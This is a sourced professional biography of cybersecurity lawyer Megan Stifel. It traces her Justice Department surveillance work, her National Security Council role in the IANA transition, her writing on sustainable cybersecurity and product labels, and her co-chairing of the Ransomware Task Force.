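# A professional biography of Megan Stifel

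## Who is Megan Stifel, and how did she come to security law?

Megan Stifel is an American lawyer who works on cybersecurity policy. She is chief operating officer of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area that works on the security risks of new technology. Her best-known work is on ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. In 2021 she co-chaired the Ransomware Task Force (RTF), a group of companies, public bodies and non-profits that IST convened. That April the group published a plan with 48 recommendations against such attacks. Earlier she spent about eight years as a government lawyer, at the Justice Department and, on loan from it, at the White House.

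The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced on 10 September 2026 that Stifel had become its chief operating officer. She had been its chief strategy officer for almost five years, and many online biographies still give that title, including *Megan Stifel*, a profile from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, and an old page on IST's own website. Stifel (2026) still used the title on 21 April 2026, when she introduced herself to two House subcommittees in *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion*. The hearing transcripts give her name as "Megan H. Stifel", which is also a useful search term for congressional records.

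### The sources for her life

Most of the published information about Stifel's early career comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations she has worked with. The fullest is the current one, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Megan Stifel*. An older page from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where she was a nonresident senior fellow, describes her government years in almost the same sentences. Both pages say she developed the "first ever interagency international cyber capacity building data call", a phrase two people would not have written independently. The pages almost certainly derive from one text, probably Stifel's own, so a fact that appears in both has only one source.

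She has also testified to Congress at least three times since 2021. She testified under oath at a Senate hearing in June 2022, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rising Threats* (2023). The chairman, Senator Gary Peters, summarised her years in government, presumably from a biography, while Stifel herself gave her name, her job at IST and her part in the task force. At a hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2021) a year earlier, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, introduced her in much the same way, and the witnesses did not take an oath. Her testimony is therefore good evidence for her work since 2021 but weak evidence for her earlier career.

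The sources also include one career interview, *Ransomware Evolution*, a podcast episode from the cybersecurity company Forcepoint. In it, Stifel describes the task force's April 2021 report as almost two and a half years old, which dates the recording to the second half of 2023. She gives several facts that the biographies lack, including that she left government in 2014. The transcript is rough, with "NIC" where she must have meant the NSC (National Security Council) and a few sentences that make no sense, so her exact words deserve some caution. Asked how she had got to where she was, she said it was a matter of the "right place at the right time" and that she had not followed a very intentional course.

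### Her posts, with dates where they exist

Few of Stifel's posts have published start and end dates. The firmest early date is 2006, when she joined the Justice Department. She told Forcepoint that she had come there after two years in legal services, so she probably entered private practice in about 2004. If she went into practice straight from a full-time law degree, which takes three years in the United States, she started law school in about 2001 and worked on Capitol Hill before that. The Online News Association's profile *Megan Stifel*, last updated in December 2020, is consistent with this timeline, as it describes her as having worked where technology and national security meet for "over two decades".

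Most of the later dates come from pages that mention the post she held at the time. An Online News Association speaker page lists her as global policy officer of the Global Cyber Alliance (GCA), a non-profit that offers practical tools against cybersecurity risk, in October 2020. Two months later, the association's profile listed her as the alliance's executive director for the Americas, and Clarke used that title in May 2021. Yet the notice of her hiring, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Announces New Personnel, New Initiative* (2021), gives global policy officer as her most recent job. She may have held both titles at once, but no source explains the discrepancy.

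| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Staff posts on Capitol Hill, including two years with the House intelligence committee | Before law school; no source gives the years |
| Legal intern, Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, Justice Department | During law school; no source gives the year |
| Associate, Sutherland (law firm) | About 2004 to 2006 (estimate) |
| Attorney, Justice Department, at first on surveillance applications | From 2006 |
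| Director for cyber policy, National Security Division | No source gives dates; probably around 2009 |
| Counsel, Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section | No source gives dates; before the White House |
| Director for international cyber policy, National Security Council staff | No source gives a start date; ended in 2014 |
| Founder, Silicon Harbor Consultants (her own consultancy) | After government; no source gives the year |
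| Cybersecurity policy director, Public Knowledge (advocacy group) | Between 2014 and 2020; no source gives exact dates |
| Senior policy counsel, GCA | Before October 2020; no source gives a start date |
| Global policy officer, GCA | In post in October 2020 |
| Executive director for the Americas, GCA | In post in December 2020 and May 2021 |
| Co-chair, Ransomware Task Force | Early 2021 |
| Chief strategy officer, IST | Announced 1 November 2021; in post in April 2026 |
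| Chief operating officer, IST | Announced 10 September 2026 |

### Notre Dame, Capitol Hill and Indiana

Stifel took her first degree, a Bachelor of Arts, at the University of Notre Dame. Her subjects were German and international studies, and she graduated magna cum laude. Before turning to law, she worked on Capitol Hill, including two years with the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence.

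That committee oversees the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence services for the House of Representatives. Its members and cleared staff see budgets and programmes that the rest of Congress mostly does not. It also receives the Justice Department's regular reports on surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law under which the government asks a special court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. Stifel's work there is not on record, and none of the biographies gives her job title or names any other congressional office she worked in.

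She then earned a Juris Doctor, the standard American law degree, at Indiana University. The biographies use the law school's present name, the Maurer School of Law, which it adopted in 2008, when she was already at the Justice Department. None of them includes the year of either degree.

As a law student, she was a legal intern at the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, a small office that drafted the government's FISA applications and took them to the court. To get a traditional FISA order, the government must show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, whereas a normal wiretap requires probable cause that someone is committing a crime. The court usually hears only the government's side, in secret, so no opposing lawyer tests the application and much depends on the care of whoever drafts it.

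When Stifel joined the department in 2006, her first job was to prepare FISA applications, the kind of work she had seen as an intern. By then she had also spent two years with one of the committees that oversee that work. This doesn't quite fit her own account of an unplanned career. Her later moves may well have been luck, but she seems to have known early on which part of the law interested her.

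### Private practice

Between law school and the Justice Department, Stifel was an associate at a firm that the biographies call "Sutherland". This is presumably Sutherland Asbill & Brennan, which had offices in Atlanta and Washington and merged into Eversheds Sutherland in 2017. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, she advised clients on four subjects, all of which concern companies' legal obligations to the US government when they do business with foreigners.

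Sanctions are the broadest. The Treasury Department keeps lists of people, companies and organisations that Americans may not deal with, and for a few countries the ban covers nearly all trade. A client has to check its customers, suppliers and banks against the lists, freeze any listed party's property that comes into its possession, report the freeze, and apply for a licence if it wants an exception. The Treasury can fine a company even if it did not know whom it was paying.

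The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits companies from bribing foreign officials to win or keep business. This includes paying a local agent when the company knows the money will go to an official. Companies with shares listed in the United States must also keep accurate books and proper financial controls, so that nobody can record a bribe as "consulting fees". Lawyers in this field spend much of their time vetting agents and partners before the client signs anything.

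Anti-boycott law, which is less familiar, bars US companies from taking part in foreign boycotts that the US government does not support. Congress wrote the main rules in the 1970s with the Arab League's boycott of Israel in mind. If a buyer's contract requires the seller to certify that none of the goods come from Israel, the seller must refuse to do so and will generally have to report the request to the Commerce Department, even if the deal falls through.

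The last subject, foreign investment review, arises when an overseas buyer wants to buy a US business. A committee of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, examines whether the deal would endanger national security, and the president can block it. In the mid-2000s companies could choose whether to notify the committee, but if they didn't, the president could still order the buyer to sell the business after the deal had closed. A lawyer would advise whether to notify, and what promises about management or access to sensitive technology might win approval.

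The National Security Institute mentions only sanctions and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in its profile. Those may have taken up most of her time, or the profile may just be shorter. Her clients' names are not public.

The sanctions work from those two years became relevant to her later work on ransomware. A company that pays a ransom may be sending money to someone on the Treasury's sanctions list. In *Rising Threats*, her written statement to the Senate, Stifel (2022) cited the Treasury's warning about this risk among the measures meant to keep attackers from being paid. In the 2023 interview, when the host asked what tools governments were using against ransomware, she began with the sanctions list.

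### The government offices she joined

Stifel's government career ran through three offices, and each handles a different part of the same problem.

The National Security Division (NSD) handles counterterrorism, counterintelligence and the legal side of intelligence surveillance for the Justice Department. Congress created it in 2006, the year Stifel arrived, to put the department's terrorism and espionage prosecutors under the same head as its intelligence lawyers. The two groups had previously worked in separate parts of the department. The office where Stifel had been an intern became part of the new division and is now its Office of Intelligence. The division's lawyers prosecute spies and terrorists, advise intelligence agencies on whether planned operations are lawful, and handle the department's part in foreign investment review, a subject she knew from Sutherland.

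The Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS) is part of a separate branch of the department, the Criminal Division. Its prosecutors specialise in offences such as network intrusion, malware distribution and identity theft, and they advise colleagues around the country on how to obtain electronic evidence lawfully. They usually work towards charges and a trial in open court, whereas much of the NSD's intelligence work never becomes public.

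The line between the two is not always clear, because investigators often find a break-in long before they know who did it. Some hackers also work for a government while stealing for themselves. Stifel gave Forcepoint the example of hackers connected with the Chinese military whom the United States had indicted. She recalled that people thought at the time that these hackers were doing both.

The National Security Council (NSC) is formally a committee of the president and senior officials such as the secretaries of state and defence. Its White House staff coordinate security policy among government departments. A "director" on this staff is responsible for one subject and does not run a large organisation. Directors spend much of the day on the "interagency process", through which several departments agree on one government position. They call the meetings, circulate the drafts, and refer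 whatever the departments cannot settle to more senior officials.

Many NSC staff are "on detail", meaning that they work there for a limited period while remaining employees of their own departments, which often continue to pay them. Stifel served at the White House on detail from the Justice Department. In the interview she counted "eight-plus years" as a full-time employee of the NSD. She joined the department in 2006 and left government in 2014, which leaves almost no time for employment anywhere else. She was therefore probably still an NSD employee when she worked at CCIPS too, although the biographies use the word "detail" only for the White House.

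## What did she do at the Justice Department and the White House?

### Surveillance applications

Stifel's first job at the Justice Department, in 2006, was preparing FISA applications. An application usually begins when an FBI agent suspects someone of, say, spying for a foreign government and wants to monitor that person's phone. The agent sends a request to the department's intelligence lawyers. One of them turns it into a formal application with a sworn statement of facts, asking the agent questions wherever the evidence looks weak.

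The statement must identify or describe the target and give the government's reasons for believing that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or account in question. The test is stricter for American citizens and permanent residents. The lawyer generally has to connect the person's activities to a possible crime, such as espionage, and can't rely only on things the First Amendment protects, such as speeches. The application also sets out "minimisation procedures", which limit what the government may keep and share about Americans who happen to talk to the target.

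A senior official, often the FBI director, then certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to collect foreign intelligence and that normal investigative methods could not reasonably obtain it. The attorney general, the deputy attorney general or the head of the NSD must also approve the application as a whole. Finally, a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the application, asks for changes or refuses it. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government has to apply again. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first but must apply to the court within days.

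The Institute for Security and Technology adds that Stifel gave legal and policy guidance to the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, but it offers no examples. When Forcepoint asked her for the most important lesson of her career, she said that questioning something helps everyone involved, though people can take it as an attack. Her first example was asking whether the law authorises the government to carry out a particular activity.

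### Cyber policy at the National Security Division

Stifel later became the NSD's director for cyber policy. Her biographies connect this post with two large government efforts, the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative of 2008 and the Cyberspace Policy Review of 2009.

President George W. Bush launched the initiative in January 2008 with a top-secret directive, the White House's *Cybersecurity Policy* (2008). It dealt mainly with the government's own networks. The public summary, the White House's *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative*, lists twelve projects. One was to cut the number of connections between federal networks and the internet, so that there were fewer to guard. Another was EINSTEIN 2, a set of sensors that compared traffic with the signatures of known malicious code and alerted the Department of Homeland Security to any match. Its planned successor,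 EINSTEIN 3, would inspect the full content of traffic in real time and block attacks before they did harm. Other projects covered counterintelligence, research, education, deterrence and the risk of a foreign supplier tampering with equipment before the government bought it.

This work needed lawyers who understood surveillance. A sensor that reads everything entering a government network also reads emails from private citizens, so the government has to reconcile it with wiretap law and the Fourth Amendment. Bush's directive required Homeland Security to consult the attorney general before extending EINSTEIN to full content. It also required the attorney general to issue guidelines for an FBI-run task force on cyber investigations by 1 March 2008, help write a counterintelligence plan within 180 days, and contribute to plans on supply chains and on using offensive capabilities to defend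 American systems.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Stifel coordinated the NSD's legal and policy analysis on the initiative, cybersecurity investigations, cyber operations and the telecommunications supply chain. These duties closely match the attorney general's tasks, so her job probably grew out of them. But no public document shows which papers she worked on, or whether she already held the post when the first deadlines fell.

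She also has no known part in the initiative's design. *Cybersecurity*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes several interagency groups that planned it, starting with the National Cyber Study Group. Melissa Hathaway, an adviser to the director of national intelligence, chaired that group (Patrizio, 2009, *Obama's Cybersecurity Reviewer*). The Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 2008 that virtually everything about the initiative was highly classified (Aftergood, 2010, *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program*). The White House released its summary in March 2010. The directive came out only in June 2014, after a privacy group had sought it for five years under the Freedom of Information Act (Aftergood, 2014, *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy*).

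In February 2009 President Barack Obama ordered a 60-day review of all the government's cybersecurity work and put Hathaway in charge. Her team held more than 40 meetings, including with outside groups, received more than 100 papers and analysed responses from over 20 departments and agencies. Their report, the White House's *Cyberspace Policy Review*, came out that May. Its main finding was that many agencies had overlapping powers and none had enough authority to settle conflicts between them. The team also concluded that the 2008 initiative had made progress but mostly protected the executive branch's networks, a small part of what the country depended on.

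The team recommended ten early steps, beginning with appointing a White House official to coordinate cybersecurity policy. Another was for departments to agree on legal analyses of the most important issues. "Scores of legal issues" had come up during the review, including where the government could place monitoring software, which agencies could share the resulting data, and what powers the government had to protect privately owned infrastructure. The reviewers described the relevant law as a patchwork, because Congress had written separate rules for telephones, broadcasting and computers before the technologies merged. They also warned that asking Congress or the courts to make it more consistent could make some government defences harder to run. According to her biographies, Stifel coordinated the NSD's analysis and belonged to the interagency group that developed the review.

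They also list her in the group behind the White House's *International Strategy for Cyberspace* (2011). Howard Schmidt, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, called it the country's first comprehensive strategy of this kind in his announcement, *Launching the U.S. International Strategy for Cyberspace* (Schmidt, 2011). The stated goal was an "open, interoperable, secure, and reliable" network, which the United States would pursue through diplomacy, defence and development aid.

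Much of the strategy concerns norms, or shared expectations of how governments should behave online. Under these norms, states should respect free expression and privacy, prosecute cybercriminals, and not arbitrarily cut people off from the internet. They should also accept that businesses, engineers and civic groups have a say in running it. The administration claimed the right to answer a serious cyberattack with any necessary means, including military force, but promised to exhaust other options before using force whenever it could. It also committed to helping poorer countries protect their networks. Stifel later handled two of these subjects at the White House, internet governance and help for other countries. In 2023 she was still using the strategy's four adjectives almost word for word.

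A shorter biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group that has hosted her as a speaker, describes her part in all three policies in almost the same words. The society notes that speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this one is not independent confirmation.

### Computer crime cases

As counsel at CCIPS, Stifel worked with law enforcement agencies to investigate and prosecute identity theft, network intrusion and malware distribution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it an offence to break into a network or knowingly send out code that damages a computer. Identity theft has its own statutes, and prosecutors often add it to hacking charges when intruders use stolen names or card numbers.

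None of her biographies names a case, a defendant or a court, so it's unclear whether she appeared at trials or mainly advised other prosecutors. They also differ on when she worked at CCIPS. The biographies from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Atlantic Council place CCIPS after her cyber policy post, just before the White House. But the author's note to *Maintaining U.S. Leadership on Internet Governance*, a brief that Stifel (2017) wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, puts CCIPS first. The first version is a little more likely, because she started on FISA work in 2006 and her cyber policy work concerned an initiative of January 2008, which leaves little time for work as a prosecutor in between.

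### Giving up the internet's address book

Stifel then went on detail to the NSC staff as director for international cyber policy. Her job was to extend the administration's cybersecurity policy abroad, including in talks with other governments. The best-documented policy from this period is the decision to end American oversight of the IANA functions, the central record-keeping for internet names and numbers.

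Computers find one another by number, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and where to find its servers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, handled changes to this file. It also allocated blocks of internet addresses and kept the registers of technical codes that let different machines communicate, as the law firm Reed Smith (2014) explained. ICANN did this work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department.

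The American role was mostly procedural. If a country wanted to change the servers for its national domain, ICANN checked the request, NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed the rules, and the company Verisign edited the file. NTIA did not run the internet or decide what people could put on it. Still, other governments could reasonably dislike needing U.S. approval to change their own national domains.

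The United States had meant to give up this role much earlier. In 1997 President Bill Clinton ordered the Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system. Officials hoped to finish by 2000 but missed that date, and the contract with ICANN continued. In her 2017 brief, Stifel argued that this delay undermined the American case for "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers, civic groups and governments decide together. Russia and China wanted governments to make the rules. In 2012 the United States refused to sign a treaty partly because it might give a UN body more power over the internet, and countries that did sign accused the United States of hypocrisy. A year later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about American surveillance. Other countries then argued that the United States was using its central place in the network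 to spy.

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role and asked ICANN to organise a proposal. The proposal needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- It had to support and strengthen the multistakeholder model.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure, stable and resilient.
- It had to meet the needs of the people and companies that use the IANA services.
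- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would put a government or an intergovernmental organisation in its place.

Stifel's biographies credit her with having "developed and coordinated the interagency process" that led to the announcement. Some independent evidence doesn't name her but is roughly what one would expect if an NSC director had been running the process. A conservative group, Americans for Limited Government, obtained NTIA emails under the Freedom of Information Act, and the lawyer Philip Corwin analysed them in CircleID's *NTIA’s FOIA Disclosures Shed Limited Light on IANA Transition Decision* (2014). According to one email, the four conditions came out of "a protracted interagency discussion". The White House was closely involved in the timing and wording of the announcement, which was moved forward by two weeks.

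Corwin could not tell from the emails which departments took part or when they started, so he left open whether the government had long planned the move or had rushed it out to limit the damage from Snowden's leaks. Stifel's brief suggests that both are partly true, since she traced the decision to the treaty dispute as well as the leaks. Her view deserves some weight because she was close to the decision, but she was also defending it.

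### The objection and the outcome

Opponents argued that without the American contract, authoritarian governments, including Russia and China, could work to bring the internet under the United Nations and then use that control to censor it. Rosenzweig (2014) told a House subcommittee that the existing system, though imperfect, had allowed economic growth and intellectual freedom, and that the government should not rush to change it. In a version of the same testimony, the Heritage Foundation's *The Proposed Transfer of the IANA Function to ICANN*, he warned that a careless transfer could destroy the network's openness. Another objection was that NTIA might need permission from Congress to give up its role. The released emails contained no legal analysis of this question, though a senior official had told Corwin that the agency was sure it could act without permission.

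The government replied that it had already ruled out a takeover by governments as a condition of the transfer. Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, also told a Washington audience that continuing the contract would not be effective in protecting internet freedom, as Next TV's *NTIA Chief* reported. On this view, the contract increased the danger by letting Russia and China present their own plans as a correction to American control.

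The second reply is stronger. The condition applied only to the plan that NTIA approved in 2016 and could not stop governments from seeking more power afterwards. But the contract couldn't stop them either, and it gave them a grievance that other countries shared. The United States did lose a fallback, and Stifel described the transfer as effectively irreversible.

Congress slowed the transfer in December 2014 by barring NTIA from spending money on it until 30 September 2015, the day the contract was due to expire, as CircleID (2015) reported. The outside groups also needed longer than planned to agree on a proposal, according to The Daily Signal's *Government Blesses ICANN Transition*. In June 2016, NTIA found that their plan met its conditions. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September. ICANN kept the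 work but became answerable to its users and members instead of the Commerce Department.

Stifel returned to the subject in February 2017, shortly after Donald Trump, who had opposed the transfer as a candidate, became president. She called any attempt to reverse it "a grave mistake". She argued that a reversal would seem to prove Russia and China right and would anger countries such as Brazil and India, which had been moving towards the American position. Companies and civic groups would also have less reason to take part in ICANN if Washington could overrule them. But she still saw risks in the new arrangement. Critics had accused ICANN of favouring industry and mismanaging its money, and she expected authoritarian governments to seek influence through the bodies that set technical standards.

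Many people share the credit for the transfer, since several departments shaped the conditions and ICANN's participants spent two years on the plan. Strickling expected people to remember it as NTIA's biggest accomplishment in eight years, according to NPSTC's *Strickling Sees IANA Transition; BTOP Grants as Top Accomplishments* (2017). Stifel's official part was in the decision and the announcement, because she left government in 2014, before most of the work that followed.

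### Capacity building and the Snowden disclosures

Her biographies also credit her with the first interagency "data call" on international cyber capacity building. Cyber capacity building means helping other countries defend their networks, for example by training police, drafting cybercrime laws or setting up emergency response teams. In a data call, a central office asks every department to report its work on a subject. The 2011 strategy had committed the government to expand and regularise such programmes, which is hard to do without a list of the existing ones. The biographies give neither the date nor the results of the survey, and they are the only source for the claim that it was the first.

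In her 2017 brief, Stifel called on the government and industry to train more officials, engineers and activists in large developing countries, and pointed to a telecommunications training institute that American diplomats and companies had founded in 1982. She thought this kind of help mattered partly for strategic reasons, since she expected people with such training to be more likely to support American positions.

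Her biographies also list a third White House task, saying that she "supported the government's response to the unauthorized disclosures of intelligence programs". This almost certainly refers to Edward Snowden's leaks. Officials had to calm angry allies, declassify court opinions and review the surveillance programmes, and in January 2014 Obama issued new limits on how agencies could use information they collected in bulk. Stifel, a former FISA lawyer who now dealt with foreign governments, would have been useful on several of these. But "supported" is a modest word, and no source connects her with any particular measure.

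### Out of the shadows

In the 2023 interview with Forcepoint, Stifel described internet governance as the bridge between her earlier and later work. Before the White House, she had spent much of her time on how the government collects intelligence, and on the reporting and safeguards that protect people's privacy. Most of that work took place in private. Internet governance has no single global authority, so she had to deal openly with companies, academics and civic groups. She said it had let her move out of "the shadows of the national security space".

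No source gives the month of her departure in 2014 or the reason for it, and it isn't clear whether she went back to the NSD for a time after her detail ended.

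## How did she move from government to the Ransomware Task Force?

### Consultancy and fellowships

After leaving government in 2014, Stifel founded Silicon Harbor Consultants, which advises clients on cybersecurity operations and policy. The earliest dated mention of the firm is in the author's note to her February 2017 brief on internet governance, so she could have started it at any time between those dates. No source names a client. In *A Human to Know* (2018), an interview with the Washington think tank New America, she mentioned working with start-ups, which were probably clients, and with a consumer group. She almost certainly had other work besides the consultancy by then.

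She also held two fellowships, which people usually combine with other work. She was a nonresident senior fellow in the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative by February 2017. She was also a visiting fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute, a role that first appears in the Global Cyber Alliance's notice of her hiring, probably from 2019. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still listed both fellowships in a biography from around 2020 or 2021, when she was the alliance's executive director for the Americas. No source gives an end date for either.

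A third affiliation connected her with the organisation behind the Ransomware Task Force more than a year before the task force began. A speaker page from the International Association of Privacy Professionals for a 2019 conference describes her as a senior policy adviser to Technology for Global Security, the think tank that later became IST.

### The case for "sustainable cybersecurity"

The consumer group was Public Knowledge, which campaigns in Washington for the rights of technology and telecommunications users. Stifel was its cybersecurity policy director by April 2018, when it published her longest known paper from this period. She had already made part of the paper's argument in her 2017 brief, where she complained that businesses cut corners on security to be first to market, and that engineers had warned for years about flaws in the internet's basic workings. She wanted the Commerce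 Department to bring companies and engineers together to decide which flaws to fix first.

In *Securing the Modern Economy*, Stifel (2018) went further and proposed treating cybersecurity as a sustainability issue. She started from public trust. In a survey by the security company RSA, 78 per cent of respondents said they limited the personal information they put online or shared with companies. Manufacturers were connecting thousands more household and industrial devices, many badly protected. She feared that public confidence would collapse, damaging the economy and democratic institutions.

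She then explained why the usual methods were failing. Companies had first treated security as a compliance checklist. Many had since moved to risk management, which concentrates on protecting what matters most to the company. Stifel thought this was better, but it mainly protects a company's own network. A refrigerator maker that has only recently begun connecting its products to the internet can manage its own risks well and still sell a product that endangers others. She told New America that companies had to move from asking "how secure is my network" to asking "how secure is my product".

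In her view, the market did not correct this because buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one and sellers misjudged what buyers wanted. She cited a study in which businesses said they would pay 15 per cent more for secure internet routing, while their internet providers underestimated how much they cared. But she doubted that customers should always have to pay extra for security.

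Stifel proposed treating the internet as a shared resource. She argued that everyone who uses or builds it should understand how their choices affect others and help keep it usable in the future. Some officials and companies were calling for a cybersecurity "moonshot", a single large national effort like the Apollo programme. Stifel saw some value in this as motivation, but pointed out that security work never ends and that a moonshot gave consumers no obvious role.

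Much of her plan depended on openness. Investors already used companies' environmental reports to compare them, and she wanted companies to report on security in the same way. She wanted manufacturers to publish a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a product's software, so that a customer who hears of a flaw in one component can check which products contain it. She also wanted them to state how long they will support a device and to sell no products with known defects. She asked consumers to install updates, back up their data and use two-factor authentication. She asked governments to buy secure products, reconsider who is legally liable for insecure ones, and refrain from activities that undermine trust in technology. The last request is interesting because she is a former intelligence lawyer, but she gave no examples of such activities.

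Stifel cited a 2016 law review article by Scott Shackelford, Timothy Fort and Danuvasin Charoen that had already applied lessons from the green movement to cyberattacks. A similar HuffPost article, *Sustainable Cybersecurity*, suggests that companies combine their environmental and security reports and develop a digital version of LEED, the green building standard. Stifel's contribution was mostly a list of practical actions for each group.

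### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is most useful for explaining who pays for bad security. In October 2016, attackers took over thousands of poorly protected devices and used them to flood part of the internet's infrastructure with traffic, which cut many people off from Twitter, Amazon and other sites. The devices' makers and owners bore little of the cost, much as a factory doesn't pay for the damage its waste does downstream, so they had little reason to spend money on preventing it.

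The environmental comparison works less well as a guide to action. Attackers, unlike pollution, adapt by looking for whatever is still unprotected. Installing filters in nine factories out of ten makes the air much cleaner, but securing nine cameras out of ten may still leave enough insecure ones for a large attack. Environmental progress also relied heavily on compulsion, such as emissions limits and bans on leaded petrol. Stifel's own example of a country changing course was China, whose government began an aggressive campaign against pollution. She allowed for "tailored regulatory actions" where necessary, but most of the measures on her list were voluntary.

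She tried to close this gap by arguing that good practice pays. Her evidence included a Harvard Business School study that found higher stock returns at companies with strong sustainability policies. This is a correlation, and successful companies may have more money to spend on such policies. Her evidence that security pays was weaker, and two of the three sources she cited were trade magazine articles. Stifel conceded at the outset that "all analogies ultimately break down". Her analogy explains why the market produces insecure devices but gives little reason to think that voluntary action will change that.

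### A label for secure products

She next made a more specific proposal in *Security Shield* (2019), a Public Knowledge paper she wrote with Dylan Gilbert, a policy fellow there. It called for a label on products whose makers had followed recognised security practices, modelled on Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient appliances. According to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘Energy Star’ for cybersecurity*, the scheme would be voluntary, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, could run it. The government could then create demand by favouring labelled products in its purchases.

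One objection is that a refrigerator's energy use stays roughly the same, while a connected device can become unsafe as soon as someone discovers a flaw in it. Energy Central's *Requirements International IoT Device Trust Label* makes this case against fixed labels, which may give buyers a false sense of security. Buyers also gain less from a secure camera than from an efficient refrigerator that cuts their electricity bill, because much of the camera's benefit goes to strangers.

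A partial solution is to put a simple mark on the box and more detail online, where the maker can update it. NIST's *Consumer IoT Label Discussion Paper* (2021) favoured this design. In January 2025 the White House launched the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label with a shield logo and criteria set by NIST (SiliconANGLE, *White House introduces US Cyber Trust Mark*, 2025). The label closely resembles what Stifel and Gilbert proposed six years earlier, though no source shows that their paper influenced it.

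### The Global Cyber Alliance

Stifel probably moved to the Global Cyber Alliance (GCA) in 2019. The conference page from that year lists her as GCA's senior policy counsel, but the biography below still has her working at Public Knowledge. In GCA's *Welcome to the Club*, its president, Philip Reitinger, praised her as a "doer". She was to advise on policy, work with American partners and get more people to use GCA's tools. Judging by when each title first appears, she then became global policy officer and, by the end of 2020, executive director for the Americas.

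The Manhattan district attorney's office, the City of London Police and the non-profit Center for Internet Security had founded GCA in 2015. It mostly promotes free measures that work but that few people use. One is DMARC, a standard against forged email. The owner of a domain publishes an instruction that tells other mail servers what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from it, such as reject them. Another is Quad9, a service that GCA helped to create. When someone clicks a link, the computer looks up the site's numerical address, and Quad9 does not supply it if the site is on a list of known malicious ones. The job suited Stifel's views, since her 2018 paper had recommended DMARC for companies and, for consumers, browsers that filter out bad sites.

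The alliance also offers these measures in toolkits for people without technical staff, including small businesses, election offices and journalists. The journalists' toolkit helps users list their devices and accounts, install updates, strengthen their logins, avoid fraudulent emails and back up their files. Freelance reporters may have to protect confidential sources without help from an IT department. These steps stop many common attacks but protect much less against a government with advanced spyware.

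Stifel directed the alliance's Capacity and Resilience Program and worked to bring security resources to at-risk groups, according to the Online News Association. She also spoke at the association's 2020 conference, which included a session for journalists on "How Not to Get Hacked". No source gives the program's budget or the number of people it helped.

### The Ransomware Task Force

Ransomware was not yet a main subject of Stifel's writing in 2018, and her sustainability paper mentions it only in the titles of two articles cited in footnotes. By the end of 2020 it had become far more damaging. She later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the average payment had risen from $43,593 in 2019 to $170,696, using figures from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Criminals had hit nearly 2,400 American government bodies, health facilities and schools in a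 year. Many also copied victims' files before locking them and threatened to publish the copies, so even victims with good backups faced pressure to pay. Coveware found this threat in half of the attacks it studied in the third quarter of 2020 and in 70 per cent in the fourth.

IST convened the RTF in response, and its members worked on their plan for about four months. More than 50 organisations took part and divided the work among groups. John Davis, a retired major general at the security company Palo Alto Networks, co-chaired the group on preparing for attacks. An older IST biography calls Stifel a working group co-chair too, but no source names her group. Her usual title, "co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force", therefore seems to mean that she helped to lead one part of it. The preparation group would have fitted GCA's work, but Davis did not name his co-chair in his testimony.

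The task force published its report on 29 April 2021. Its members did not expect to eliminate ransomware. They wanted to make it less profitable and easier to manage, and organised 48 recommendations under four goals: deter attacks, disrupt the criminals' business, help organisations prepare, and respond better when attacks succeed. Davis said that the measures would work best together, under constant pressure. Five had priority:

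- Governments should make ransomware a diplomatic and law enforcement priority and press countries that shelter the criminals to stop.
- The White House should lead a campaign involving the whole US government, with help from private companies.
- Governments should set up funds to help victims recover, and require anyone who pays a ransom to report it.
- Experts from several countries should agree on a framework, a clear set of steps for preventing and recovering from attacks.
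- Governments should regulate cryptocurrency businesses more closely, because criminals usually take payment in cryptocurrency.

### What she asked Congress to do

On 5 May 2021, six days after the report came out, Stifel and Davis presented it to a House subcommittee. She began by saying that many attackers had safe havens in countries whose governments were unwilling or unable to arrest them, and that if the United States protected only itself, they could move on to victims elsewhere. She therefore called for an international coalition that would use rewards and penalties to change those governments' behaviour. At home she wanted a joint task force of federal agencies, a hub for cooperation with companies, and clearer guidance on what companies could legally do to defend themselves.

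Her second subject was information. Companies and agencies already exchanged technical traces of attacks, such as suspicious internet addresses, but often didn't know which ones came from ransomware. Stifel wanted governments to encourage victims to report attacks voluntarily, but to require anyone who decided to pay a ransom to tell the government beforehand, giving at least the date, the amount demanded and the payment instructions. Investigators could then trace the money, and insurers might recover some of it.

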